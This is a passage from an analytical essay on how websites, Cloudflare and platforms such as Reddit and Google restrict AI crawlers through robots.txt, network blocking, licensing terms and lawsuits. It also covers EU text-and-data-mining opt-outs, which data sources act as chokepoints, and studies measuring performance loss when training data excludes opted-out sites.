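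Andrews reaches "four in 10" by adding the 27.2% of sites that supposedly ban all crawlers with a wildcard rule. That figure is hard to believe, because a wildcard rule without exceptions would also block Google's search crawler. Longpre and colleagues found complete bans on that crawler for only 1.0% of tokens in the largest C4 sources, and Mehri and colleagues found no blanket bans among their 569 sites.

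Counts based on robots.txt miss sites that block crawlers directly. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose by 336% in the year to mid-2025. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tested how news sites responded to a crawler calling itself Anthropic-AI. About 18% of the reputable sites appeared to block it, compared with 10% of the misinformation sites. Anthropic-AI is one of the two names that Anthropic had disowned, so the test may be weak evidence about access for the company's real crawler. The results still suggest that direct blocking, like robots.txt, closes off a larger share of reliable news sites than of unreliable ones.

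### Whether crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested compliance by changing the robots.txt rules on the websites of their institution, Duke University, and watching how 130 self-declared bots responded over 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. A university's websites may not attract the same crawlers as a newspaper's.

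TollBit has far more data from publishers, but it also sells them bot monitoring and content licensing. It found that 13.26% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reports 30% for the fourth quarter. PPC Land (2026) reports a narrower TollBit finding that, in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached URLs that European sites had disallowed.

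A page fetcher loads a page to help a chatbot answer a question someone has just asked, rather than to collect training data. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to these visits because a user started them. Perplexity takes the same view, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's policy. Its figures are therefore good evidence that robots.txt doesn't keep AI companies off a page, but weak evidence that their training crawlers disobey it.

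Bytespider, a crawler run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, may be an exception. It reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. Mehri and colleagues class it as a training crawler, though ByteDance publishes no documentation to confirm this.

### Cloudflare's defaults

More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its default settings can affect more pages than any publisher's policy. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) recounts that in July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI training crawlers on all new domains unless the owner chose otherwise. This reversed the default under robots.txt, which allowed crawlers unless the owner opted out.

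A year later, Cloudflare divided AI traffic into search, training and agents (software that visits a page on a person's behalf). Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced that from 15 September 2026 new domains would, by default, block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements but admit search crawlers. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* adds that free accounts would also switch to these settings unless their owners opted out.

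The hardest problem was what to do about Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, because Cloudflare says that each collects pages for both search and training. Earlier training blocks had spared them to protect sites' search rankings. In July Cloudflare said it would start blocking them on any site that refused training. On 15 September it backed down and added a milder setting called "Disallow AI Training", which works in two ways:

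- The three search companies can keep crawling, and Cloudflare adds a rule against training to the site's robots.txt file.
- Cloudflare blocks other training crawlers, including those that Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI run only for training.

Owners can still choose a full block, but it now removes their sites from the three companies' search crawls. According to Rijo, existing training blocks now produce the robots.txt rule instead.

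This arrangement treats competitors differently. A site can block OpenAI's training crawler from its pages, but it relies on Google's promise not to train on pages Google has already copied. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, notes that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs. Microsoft plans to support the new robots.txt rule from early 2027, so until then the rule has no effect on Bingbot.

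The 17% of Cloudflare's sites that block training may include many whose owners never changed a default setting. AI developers face the same block either way, but the figure isn't a reliable measure of how many website owners object to AI training.

### Prices and licence terms

When Cloudflare introduced its default block in 2025, it also launched a marketplace called Pay Per Crawl, where a site could charge an AI company each time its crawler fetched a page, instead of choosing between free access and none. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that publishers would earn money according to use instead, because a chatbot may use an article a thousand times after a crawler fetches it once (TechCentral.ie, 2026). This is fairer to writers of popular articles, but publishers then need a reliable count of how often another company's product uses their work.

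There is little evidence of how much money has changed hands. In their review of the first year, Weiss and colleagues say that a market "has emerged", counting more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but describe licensing as still "largely bespoke". They don't say how many sites use Pay Per Crawl or how much those sites earned. Cloudflare wants to run this market, so it would have good reason to publish impressive numbers if it had them.

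Other systems let site owners state terms in a form that crawlers can read. Cloudflare's Content Signals add a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no` to robots.txt. The line specifies permitted uses and applies to every crawler, so owners don't need to know each crawler's name. In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing another field for specifying whether a company may keep nothing, quote the page with a link, or reproduce it in full. CircleID reports that Cloudflare presents these preferences as contractual, but technically they remain requests.

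Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit and Yahoo backed in 2025, lets a robots.txt file link to a licence that can include a price. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes another protocol for consent and payment. It calls several earlier files, including llms.txt and ai.txt, "declarations with nothing behind them".

Mehri and colleagues found a Content-Signal line on 26 (4.6%) of the 569 startup sites they checked. The rate may well be higher among publishers, who have more to license. Publishing terms also achieves little if AI systems don't read them, and PPC Land reports that 97% of llms.txt files, which site owners write for language models, received no requests from AI systems.

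### Archives and academic crawlers

Some websites block Common Crawl because AI developers use its archive. In April 2024, the share of the biggest C4 sources that completely banned Common Crawl was as large as the share that completely banned Anthropic. In Zyte's 2026 survey, 7.3% of popular sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, by name, and 12 sites blocked it for every one that explicitly allowed it, compared with 5 to 1 for OpenAI's GPTBot.

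Blocking CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, makes sense for a publisher that objects to training, because OpenAI and other developers can get a site's pages through Common Crawl. But large AI companies can run their own crawlers, whereas many academics can't. More than 10,000 research articles cite Common Crawl, according to Longpre and colleagues, and many of those articles have nothing to do with AI.

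The Internet Archive has the same difficulty. It has preserved more than a trillion web pages since 1996, and courts, journalists and historians rely on them, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. By April 2026, Reddit and 23 major news sites were blocking the crawler the Archive commonly uses for the Wayback Machine, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* describes the effect on small newsrooms and cites an editor in New York State who depends on the Archive for articles from local papers that have since closed.

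Publishers worry that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive instead of from them. The Archive says that it uses rate limits, filtering and monitoring to stop abuse. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* points out that the Guardian had not documented any case of an AI company scraping its pages through the Wayback Machine when it limited the Archive's access. But the worry has some basis, since developers plainly did take publishers' articles from Common Crawl.

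The Guardian's solution does less damage than a complete block. It lets the Internet Archive's crawler in but removes its articles from the Archive's API and filters them out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. Readers lose access to the archived articles, but copies still exist if the newspaper later changes its mind or closes. Under a complete block, if a page changes before anyone else saves it, the earlier version is lost. Complete blocks would also make studies like *Consent in Crisis* harder, because it relied on the Wayback Machine for past versions of robots.txt files.

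Academics who run their own crawlers face the same defences as AI companies. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular websites with four automated browser set-ups. Sites blocked 15% of visits with one common set-up and 7% with the others. Blocking was most common on sites served by Cloudflare (37%) and Akamai (26%). Sites use these defences against password theft and other attacks as well as scraping, so not all of the blocking is a response to AI.

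The missing sites can distort research on subjects such as online tracking, because they are not a random sample of the web. Readers often can't tell how serious the problem is. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 papers that used automated browsers to study websites, and 83% didn't mention blocking.

### Small developers, early copies and Google

Small AI developers have an advantage under robots.txt because website owners often haven't heard of them. Among sites in the 2024 audit that barred at least one of the organisations studied, 91.5% barred OpenAI, but only 52.3% barred Cohere, a smaller AI company. A developer not named in any robots.txt file could obey every rule and still collect most of the web.

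Cloudflare blocks unverified bots at the network level by default, so a new developer has to identify itself and show that it doesn't abuse its access. Even then, it can crawl only the sites that permit its type of crawler. This is reasonable protection against anonymous scrapers, but it also means that a start-up needs approval from Cloudflare, which didn't create the content, to crawl a large part of the web.

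Companies that copied web pages before sites restricted crawling keep those copies, because a new robots.txt rule applies only to future crawls. Newcomers can make up part of this head start by downloading old snapshots from Common Crawl, which began archiving pages in 2008, for as long as the snapshots remain available. They are at a greater disadvantage with pages that Common Crawl never captured and with anything published after a site closed to crawlers. An older company may already have the pages Common Crawl missed, but it also needs continued access to get the newer material.

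Google has that access because sites need its search traffic. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google provides about 88% of referrals, which are visits that come through links on other sites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 showing that Google crawled about 14 pages for every visitor it sent, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. It also reports that nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search crawlers between July 2025 and January 2026.

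Blocking AI companies may hurt publishers too. PPC Land describes a study from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. If that result is correct, AI companies also have leverage over publishers, though much less than Google has.

Weiss and colleagues say Google can reach about twice as much information as leading AI companies. That probably overstates its advantage in training, because a site can admit Googlebot and still use Google-Extended to refuse some AI uses. The opt-out helps much less with AI features inside Google Search, such as the summaries above the results. Cloudflare argues that publishers can't realistically block Googlebot, so they have to let Google use their articles in those summaries, which send back little or no traffic.

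## Exclusion by contract and law

A scraper that gets past a website's defences may still face a lawsuit. But users of a platform such as Reddit usually own the copyright in their posts, so the platform needs some other legal ground for keeping copiers out. US platforms have tried their terms of use, the law of trespass and a federal ban on bypassing digital locks. Most rulings so far come from an early stage of the case, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

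### Copyright

In the US, only someone who owns a copyright or holds an exclusive licence can sue for infringement. Reddit's users give it a non-exclusive licence, so it can display their posts and license them to Google but can't sue a stranger for copying them. Reddit does own what its staff write. In its suit against the scraping company SerpApi, it pointed to tens of thousands of its own posts and comments, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). These make up fewer than four in every million posts and comments on the site.

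A platform could require users to grant it an exclusive licence to their posts. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, did this in the summer of 2012 but dropped the requirement after about three weeks. Newspapers can sue AI developers for infringement without such a licence, since they usually own the articles their staff write.

### Terms of use

Reddit's user agreement forbids scraping without permission. To sue for breach of contract, Reddit has to show that the scraper accepted the agreement. That is easy if the scraper created an account and clicked to accept the terms, but harder if it only read public pages. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled against Meta in its suit against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data. The judge found that Meta's terms did not prohibit collecting public data while logged out.

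A login wall therefore helps a platform legally as well as technically. As Reddit moves to mainly logged-in use, more of the people who copy its pages will have accepted its terms.

Contracts have two weaknesses as a means of exclusion. They normally bind only those who agree to them, so if one company breaks Reddit's terms and passes the posts to another, Reddit may have no contract claim against the second. Courts also generally award damages only for the loss the breach caused. Reddit can argue that it lost a licence fee, an argument that is easier to make now that other AI companies pay one.

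### Trespass and computer crime

Trespass to chattels is wrongful interference with someone's movable property, including a server. The California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that an owner suing over unwanted electronic messages must show that they damaged the computer or impaired its functioning.

This makes trespass hard to prove against careful scrapers. Reddit's suit against Anthropic alleges about 100,000 visits by the company's bots. Reddit has more than 100 million users a day, so it may struggle to prove that the bots harmed its servers unless each visit involved many requests. Google has a better argument against SerpApi because Google alleges billions of automated queries.

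The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, does little to help data holders stop the scraping of public pages. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that scraping profiles anyone could view probably did not count as access "without authorization". But the trial court later found that hiQ, a data analytics company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a judgment against it.

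### Preemption and the extra element

AI developers can also argue that section 301 of the US Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, these state-law claims because they amount to copyright claims under another name. Courts apply a two-part test, asking whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers and then whether the state claim protects a right equivalent to copyright. A claim survives the second part if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

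If Reddit complained only that Anthropic had copied posts and profited from them, calling this "unjust enrichment" would add nothing to a copyright claim. Trespass differs from copyright because it requires harm to a computer. Contract is harder to distinguish because, although a contract claim requires a promise, enforcing a promise only not to copy the posts would give Reddit much the same power as a copyright owner.

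Preemption matters to AI developers because it could leave Reddit with only copyright claims, which it cannot bring over most of its users' posts.

*Reddit v. Anthropic* is the leading test of this argument in an AI training case. Reddit sued in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its site to train the chatbot Claude. It made five claims under California law:

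- breach of contract
- unjust enrichment
- trespass to chattels
- interference with Reddit's contracts with its users
- unfair competition

Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that it was really about copying. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, reports that Judge Trina Thompson returned it to state court at the end of March 2026. She accepted that Reddit's content was of a kind that copyright covers, but found that every claim included an extra element beyond copying, citing "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", harm to servers, interference with privacy commitments to users and false statements by Anthropic.

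Her decision settled only where the parties would argue the case. Reddit was helped by the rule that federal judges must send a case back if they have any doubt about their jurisdiction. Thompson wrote that Anthropic was "contractually bound" by the user agreement, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations. Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain". At the hearing, the lawyer also agreed with her that the agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping, a concession that may help Reddit.

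By late September 2026, Anthropic had still not had to answer Reddit's claims on their merits. It can raise preemption again in state court, and its chances probably differ from claim to claim. Reddit's unjust enrichment claim looks weakest. In July 2026, a New York federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against SerpApi because they were essentially about copying. Another New York judge, Sidney Stein, had ruled the same way in December 2025 on an unjust enrichment claim over AI training, as Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) explains.

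### When preemption helped the scraper

Judge William Alsup, of the same California federal court as Thompson, was much less sympathetic to X's suit against Bright Data for scraping and selling public posts. He dismissed the complaint in May 2024, finding that X had not adequately alleged harm to its servers. He also held that copyright law preempted X's claims about copying and selling the posts, including its contract claim.

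Alsup based this on his finding that enforcing X's terms would interfere with the system Congress had created, rather than on the extra element test. X's users owned their posts and might be happy for others to copy them. Some of the copying might be fair use, and copyright did not protect some of the material. Enforcing the terms would have let X block copying in all of these cases. Alsup objected that X wanted a copyright owner's power to exclude people while leaving ownership of the posts, and legal responsibility for them, with its users.

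Thompson's order doesn't address Alsup's argument. A claim can contain an extra element and still interfere with copyright law, so Anthropic could still make that argument in state court, though neither federal judge's ruling binds that court.

Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law preempted the contract claim, because the promise Genius wanted to enforce was essentially a promise not to copy.

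Reddit's best response to the preemption argument is that its agreement also controls access to the site and protects users who delete their posts. The more its case depends on those terms, the better its chances of avoiding preemption, but the terms may support only a narrower remedy. For example, a company that ignored deletion requests might have to remove the deleted posts without having to pay for the others.

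### Section 1201 and SearchGuard

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) offers platforms a way around both problems, since it requires no contract and, as federal law, isn't subject to preemption. Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, when film and music companies feared people would break the encryption on discs. Section 1201 bans bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, as well as supplying tools or services for doing so. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each violation without proof of how much the plaintiff lost.

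Two lawsuits have tested whether the ban covers SearchGuard, a system Google introduced in January 2025 to keep scrapers out of its search results. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), when a search comes from an unfamiliar source, Google sends the browser a small program that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser responds without the user noticing, but most bots can't, so they get no results.

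Google says SerpApi gets past SearchGuard by making automated searches look human and sharing one successful answer among many browsers. SerpApi sells the results to customers including Nvidia, Uber and the AI search company Perplexity. SerpApi has about 42 employees and annual revenue of a few million dollars, while Google's search business took in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

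Reddit sued first, in October 2025, naming SerpApi, two other scraping companies (Oxylabs and AWMProxy) and Perplexity as defendants. It alleges that the three scraping companies took Reddit text from Google's results pages and that Perplexity used SerpApi's service for its answers. Reddit says the scrapers opened almost 3 billion results pages containing its material in two weeks of July 2025. If each page counted as a separate violation, the minimum award would be about $600 billion. A court is unlikely to order that, but the sum shows why a small company would fear a section 1201 claim more than a contract claim.

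### Google's complaint

Google brought its own suit against SerpApi in December 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of a California federal court dismissed it on 20 July 2026.

Most search results consist of links and short text that Google did not claim as copyrighted works. The judge ruled that section 1201 cannot apply to a page with no copyrighted content, and dismissed that part of the case permanently. Some results include licensed pictures in an information box beside the links. For these, section 1201 also requires that the barrier operate "with the authority of the copyright owner". Google had licences to show the pictures, but hadn't alleged any licence terms suggesting that their owners had authorised SearchGuard. The judge let Google try again on this part.

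Gonzalez Rogers rejected several of SerpApi's other arguments, holding that a company can sue under section 1201 without owning the copyright and that Google had adequately described how SerpApi bypassed SearchGuard.

Google filed a narrower complaint on 10 August. According to SerpApi's motion to dismiss (SerpApi, 2026), Google now relied on agreements with two unnamed partners, an agreement with Reddit and its own privacy policy, but didn't quote the agreements. SerpApi argued that a duty to prevent "unauthorized access" might refer only to hackers breaking into Google's servers. It also pointed out that Google's two examples of protected pictures were a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth, now in the public domain, and a 1951 photograph of Willie Mays that Google hadn't shown to be copyrighted.

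Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the new complaint on 9 November 2026. She gave Google 21 days to amend it again (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

### Reddit's complaint

On 31 July 2026, eleven days after Google's first defeat, Engelmayer let most of Reddit's section 1201 case go ahead. Both companies complained about the same barrier, but Reddit had described its rights in more detail.

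Engelmayer found it plausible that at least some of the Reddit excerpts in Google's results were original enough for copyright. SerpApi had argued that they were too short. Its *Reddit's Lawsuit Is a Dangerous Attempt to Expand Platform Power* gave examples such as a date and a street address. Nobody can own text like that, but other excerpts ran to several sentences.

Engelmayer relied on a chain of permissions for the owner's authority. Users had granted rights to Reddit, which had allegedly required Google to protect Reddit's content from unauthorised access. He held that copyright owners don't have to approve a specific barrier, as long as they have broadly authorised measures to control access.

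SerpApi and Perplexity also argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any human visitor can read. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He allowed the claim against Perplexity as well, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had set up and run the searches itself. Hiring a scraping company may therefore not protect AI developers from liability.

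Engelmayer did dismiss a claim under section 1201(b), which covers tools for bypassing limits on what people do with a work once they have access to it. SearchGuard only controls access. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI lawsuits, reports that he later let the main section 1201 claim against Oxylabs proceed too. SerpApi has filed an antitrust counterclaim against Reddit, but he paused the exchange of evidence on it while Reddit tries to have it dismissed.

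### Whether the rulings conflict

The two July rulings are mostly compatible. Both judges accepted that a company can sue without owning the copyright and that SerpApi had allegedly bypassed SearchGuard. Google lost because it said too little about which works SearchGuard protected and who had authorised it. Engelmayer distinguished the California decision on this ground, noting that Reddit had alleged specific restrictions in its licence agreement, while Google had said only that it had licences.

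The disagreement is over how much permission is enough. Engelmayer inferred authority from Reddit's user agreement and its deal with Google. Google later cited the same deal in California, but Gonzalez Rogers dismissed its complaint in November. The rulings don't clearly contradict each other, because Google had not shown her the agreement and, according to SerpApi, had taken its description of it from Reddit's lawsuit. But if Google produces the text and loses again, the two courts' rulings will be hard to reconcile.

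I think Engelmayer's approach is generous to Reddit. A user who lets Reddit display and license a comment has not obviously asked Google to keep other companies' bots away from it.

 

In practice, this may reward platforms that write detailed licences. internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, a lawyer's commentary, advises companies to document what their partners may do with data and which protective measures they may use. A platform that sells access on those terms could then find it easier to sue people who didn't buy it.

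Other rulings help show which barriers count:

| Case | Barrier | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI, December 2025 | robots.txt | Judge dismissed the section 1201 claim |
| Google v. SerpApi, July and November 2026 | SearchGuard | Judge dismissed both versions of the complaint |
| Reddit v. SerpApi, July 2026 | SearchGuard | Main section 1201 claims continue |
| YouTube creators v. Runway AI | YouTube's limits on unusual request volumes | Section 1201 claim continues |

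The Ziff Davis ruling fits the technical facts, since robots.txt is only a request. In the Runway case, creators allege that the AI video company kept switching internet addresses to avoid YouTube's limits while collecting training videos, according to SDNY Blog, which covers New York's federal courts. A site that enforces its limits therefore has a better claim than one that only publishes a request.

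### Fair use and training

AI developers sued for copyright infringement in the US can argue fair use, which allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the developer copied and the effect on the work's market.

Two California rulings from June 2025 favoured developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm, and suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs would often win. Four months earlier, a federal judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters's legal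 summaries to build a competing research tool.

Developers are still litigating the fair use defence. At an October 2026 hearing in a case about song lyrics, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that in November a judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend them.

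Even a complete victory on fair use would not defeat Reddit's contract claim. Fair use limits the rights that copyright gives an owner, whereas a contract claim rests on a promise. Suppose an archive shows a biographer a private letter after the biographer agrees not to quote it. Printing two lines might be fair use, but it would still break the agreement. Fair use becomes relevant to Reddit's terms only if a court accepts a preemption argument like Alsup's, that enforcing the terms would take away freedoms copyright law was meant to leave people.

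### The European opt-out

The EU deals with training through two exceptions in its 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural institutions a similar exception for scientific research, and rights holders can't opt out of it.

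The right to opt out under Article 4 belongs to the rights holder. A newspaper can opt out for its own articles, but whether Reddit can do the same for its users' posts depends on what rights they have given it. Reddit can still rely on its terms of use, because the directive prevents contracts from overriding Article 3 but not Article 4.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy to identify and respect these opt-outs. Courts are still working out the limits of the exceptions. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, holding that the text and data mining exception did not cover the memorised lyrics. A month later, a Hamburg appeals court sided with LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded a photographer's picture while building a dataset for AI training.

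### A private property right in public text

Critics argue that platforms are using contracts and section 1201 to create a property right that no legislature gave them. Unlike copyright, a platform's terms need not expire, permit fair use or leave facts free for anyone to copy. The terms can also stop AI companies from training on a post even if its author would like them all to.

Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) makes this case against Reddit's suit, pointing out that Reddit doesn't own most of the material at issue and that the scrapers took it from Google. The article overstates the risk when it warns that a win for Reddit would close off most of the open internet, because section 1201 would still require a real barrier and a copyrighted work. But the concern is reasonable, since many websites already have barriers and nearly all have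 some copyrighted text.

Platforms reply that they are protecting their users. If someone deletes a Reddit post about an addiction or a miscarriage, Reddit can require a licensed partner to remove it too, but it has no such arrangement with an unknown scraper. Engelmayer accepted that bypassing the deletion feature could damage Reddit's reputation. The argument is strong for deleted posts but much weaker for posts that users have left public. Reddit also says in the same lawsuit that it lost profits, so privacy is not its only concern.

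Server costs are another fair complaint. Google says it has to answer billions of automated searches that bring it no benefit. This would justify limiting requests or charging what they cost to serve, but not controlling what people do with the text afterwards. Reddit can also make little use of this complaint against SerpApi, because Google's servers handled the searches.

### Academic scrapers

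Researchers face the same laws as commercial scrapers but usually have less money for lawyers. Their risk depends largely on how they collect the data. A sociologist who slowly copies public pages without an account has probably not agreed to a contract or harmed a server. Logging in makes a contract claim easier. Disguising a bot as a person to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to screen out bots, could lead to a claim under section 1201 of US copyright law.

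Engelmayer's ruling makes that last method riskier, because a research crawler that imitates a human visitor does much the same thing as SerpApi's. However, a US court must cancel the damages if a non-profit educational institution proves that it had no reason to know it was breaking section 1201, though this will become harder to prove as rulings accumulate. Since 2021 an exemption has also let university researchers break the copy protection on films and e-books to analyse them by computer, but it doesn't cover scraping social media.

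Researchers with a good defence may still have to pay to fight a lawsuit. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, accusing it of scraping posts for its critical reports. The group had to defend itself for eight months before a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. A university's lawyers may reasonably advise against a project even if the university would probably win in court.

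European researchers have firmer protection for copying, because a platform's terms can't override the Article 3 exception. But the exception applies only to material they can lawfully access, and it doesn't require a platform to give them access.

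## When a data source is a chokepoint

Keeping AI developers away from data gives its holder little power if they can manage without it. A source is a chokepoint only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone needs it for a particular purpose.
- They can't readily replace it.
- The holder can keep them from using it.

A source can be large or valuable without being a chokepoint. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a training collection made only of public domain and openly licensed text. US patents make up 36% of the filtered collection, but the researchers gave them just 4% of the training mixture, partly because patents don't read like ordinary language. Wikipedia and its sister projects make up 3% of the collection, but the researchers repeated that text six times, raising its share of the mixture to almost 9%. They clearly considered Wikipedia more valuable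 per page than patents, but neither source is a chokepoint, because anyone may copy both.

Whether a data source is a chokepoint also depends on who needs the data and why. Researchers who study the social network X need its posts, but a developer who wants a model to write fluent English can use billions of other pages.

### Six sources compared

The table gives a rough judgement of six sources from an AI developer's point of view.

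| Source | Need | Substitutes | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Probably high | Few of similar quality | Very weak |
| X | Low for general training, higher for live events | News sites and other networks | Strong |
| Reddit | Unclear for old posts, higher for fresh advice | Many for old posts, fewer for new ones | Growing |
| YouTube | High for video models, low for text models | Few on the same scale | Partial |
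| News archives | Low in English tests, higher in Norwegian ones | Many in English, fewer in Norwegian | Weak once others have copies |
| Search indexes | High for answering current questions | Few and expensive | Partial |

Wikipedia does not meet the exclusion condition. Its licence lets anyone copy and republish the articles, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, offers the whole database for download.

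X can exclude most developers because it charges for its API and restricts the use of posts for AI training. But developers seem able to build general-purpose models without those posts. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that Common Crawl, the archive many developers start with, leaves out pages behind a login and so lacks much of social media. xAI has trained Grok on X's posts, which should give Grok a large advantage if they were indispensable. Yet Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, cite a December 2025 estimate that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had 73.9% of the chatbot market and Google's Gemini had 14.6%, which left less than 12% for Grok and all other chatbots. Market share is a crude measure of a model's quality, but these figures give no sign that Grok's rivals needed X's posts.

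Reddit is a closer case. Its users answer questions that no encyclopedia covers, such as whether a particular boiler is noisy. For older posts, developers can use copies made before 2023 or text from other forums. New posts are harder to replace, and Reddit is restricting access to them. None of the experiments described below removed Reddit alone, so they can't show how much worse a model would perform without it.

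YouTube's users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, according to *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026). Kandpal and colleagues transcribed 470,000 hours of openly licensed speech from YouTube, about as much as users upload in 16 hours. The transcripts made up only 0.5% of their training mixture, and the text models trained on it still worked reasonably well. A company building a video model needs YouTube much more and would struggle to find a comparable collection. Google, which owns YouTube, has told other companies that using its videos to train models breaks its terms. Creators suing Runway AI allege that the company evaded YouTube's limits. If they are right, Google can't fully enforce those terms.

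A search index is the database of web pages that a search engine consults to answer queries. A chatbot needs one to answer questions about this morning's news, although a model can learn language without it. Building an index requires crawling much of the web repeatedly, and many sites that allow Google's crawler block others. Radsch notes that after Reddit made its deal with Google, no other search engine had access to Reddit. OpenAI launched its own search product in October 2024, so a rich company can enter the market. Perplexity allegedly bought scraped copies of Google's results instead, which suggests that it needed them and that Google's barriers didn't stop all scraping.

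YouTube and search indexes therefore come closest to being chokepoints.

### Weak alone, strong together

Suppose a developer trains a model on ten cooking forums. Removing any one forum lowers the model's test score by 1 point, but removing all ten lowers it by 30. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because the forums overlap. If one disappears, the other nine still include advice on rescuing a split sauce. Once most have gone, the remaining forums no longer replace what is lost. After the first removal, the other nine lower the score by an average of more than 3 points each.

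Each forum has little bargaining power because the developer would lose only 1 point without it and won't pay more than that point is worth. Ten separate deals would cost the developer at most the value of 10 points, even though the forums together supply 30. But the developer needs the forums as a group, so if all ten could refuse at once, they could ask for up to the value of all 30 points.

Data holders have difficulty refusing access together. Once nine of ten forums have withdrawn, the last one is the developer's only source, so it can earn far more than 1 point's worth by supplying its data. Competitors who agree to refuse a customer may also violate competition law. A shared technical default avoids some of these problems. When Cloudflare blocks training crawlers on new domains, many small sites withdraw at the same time without having to agree.

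Overlap between data sources also makes some experiments misleading. If ten cooking forums cover much the same material, researchers who removed one at a time would find only a tiny drop in performance each time and might conclude that cooking forums hardly matter. They also have to remove whole groups of forums to measure what the forums contribute together.

### What models lose when websites opt out

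In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance developers lose by respecting websites' objections. They called this loss the "data compliance gap", the difference in test scores between a model trained on a full collection of data and one trained in the same way without the sites that had opted out.

The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl. They removed every site whose robots.txt file barred at least one of about a dozen AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens from either the original or the filtered collection.

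The model trained on everything averaged 42.5% across ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the remaining text, the average was 42.6%.

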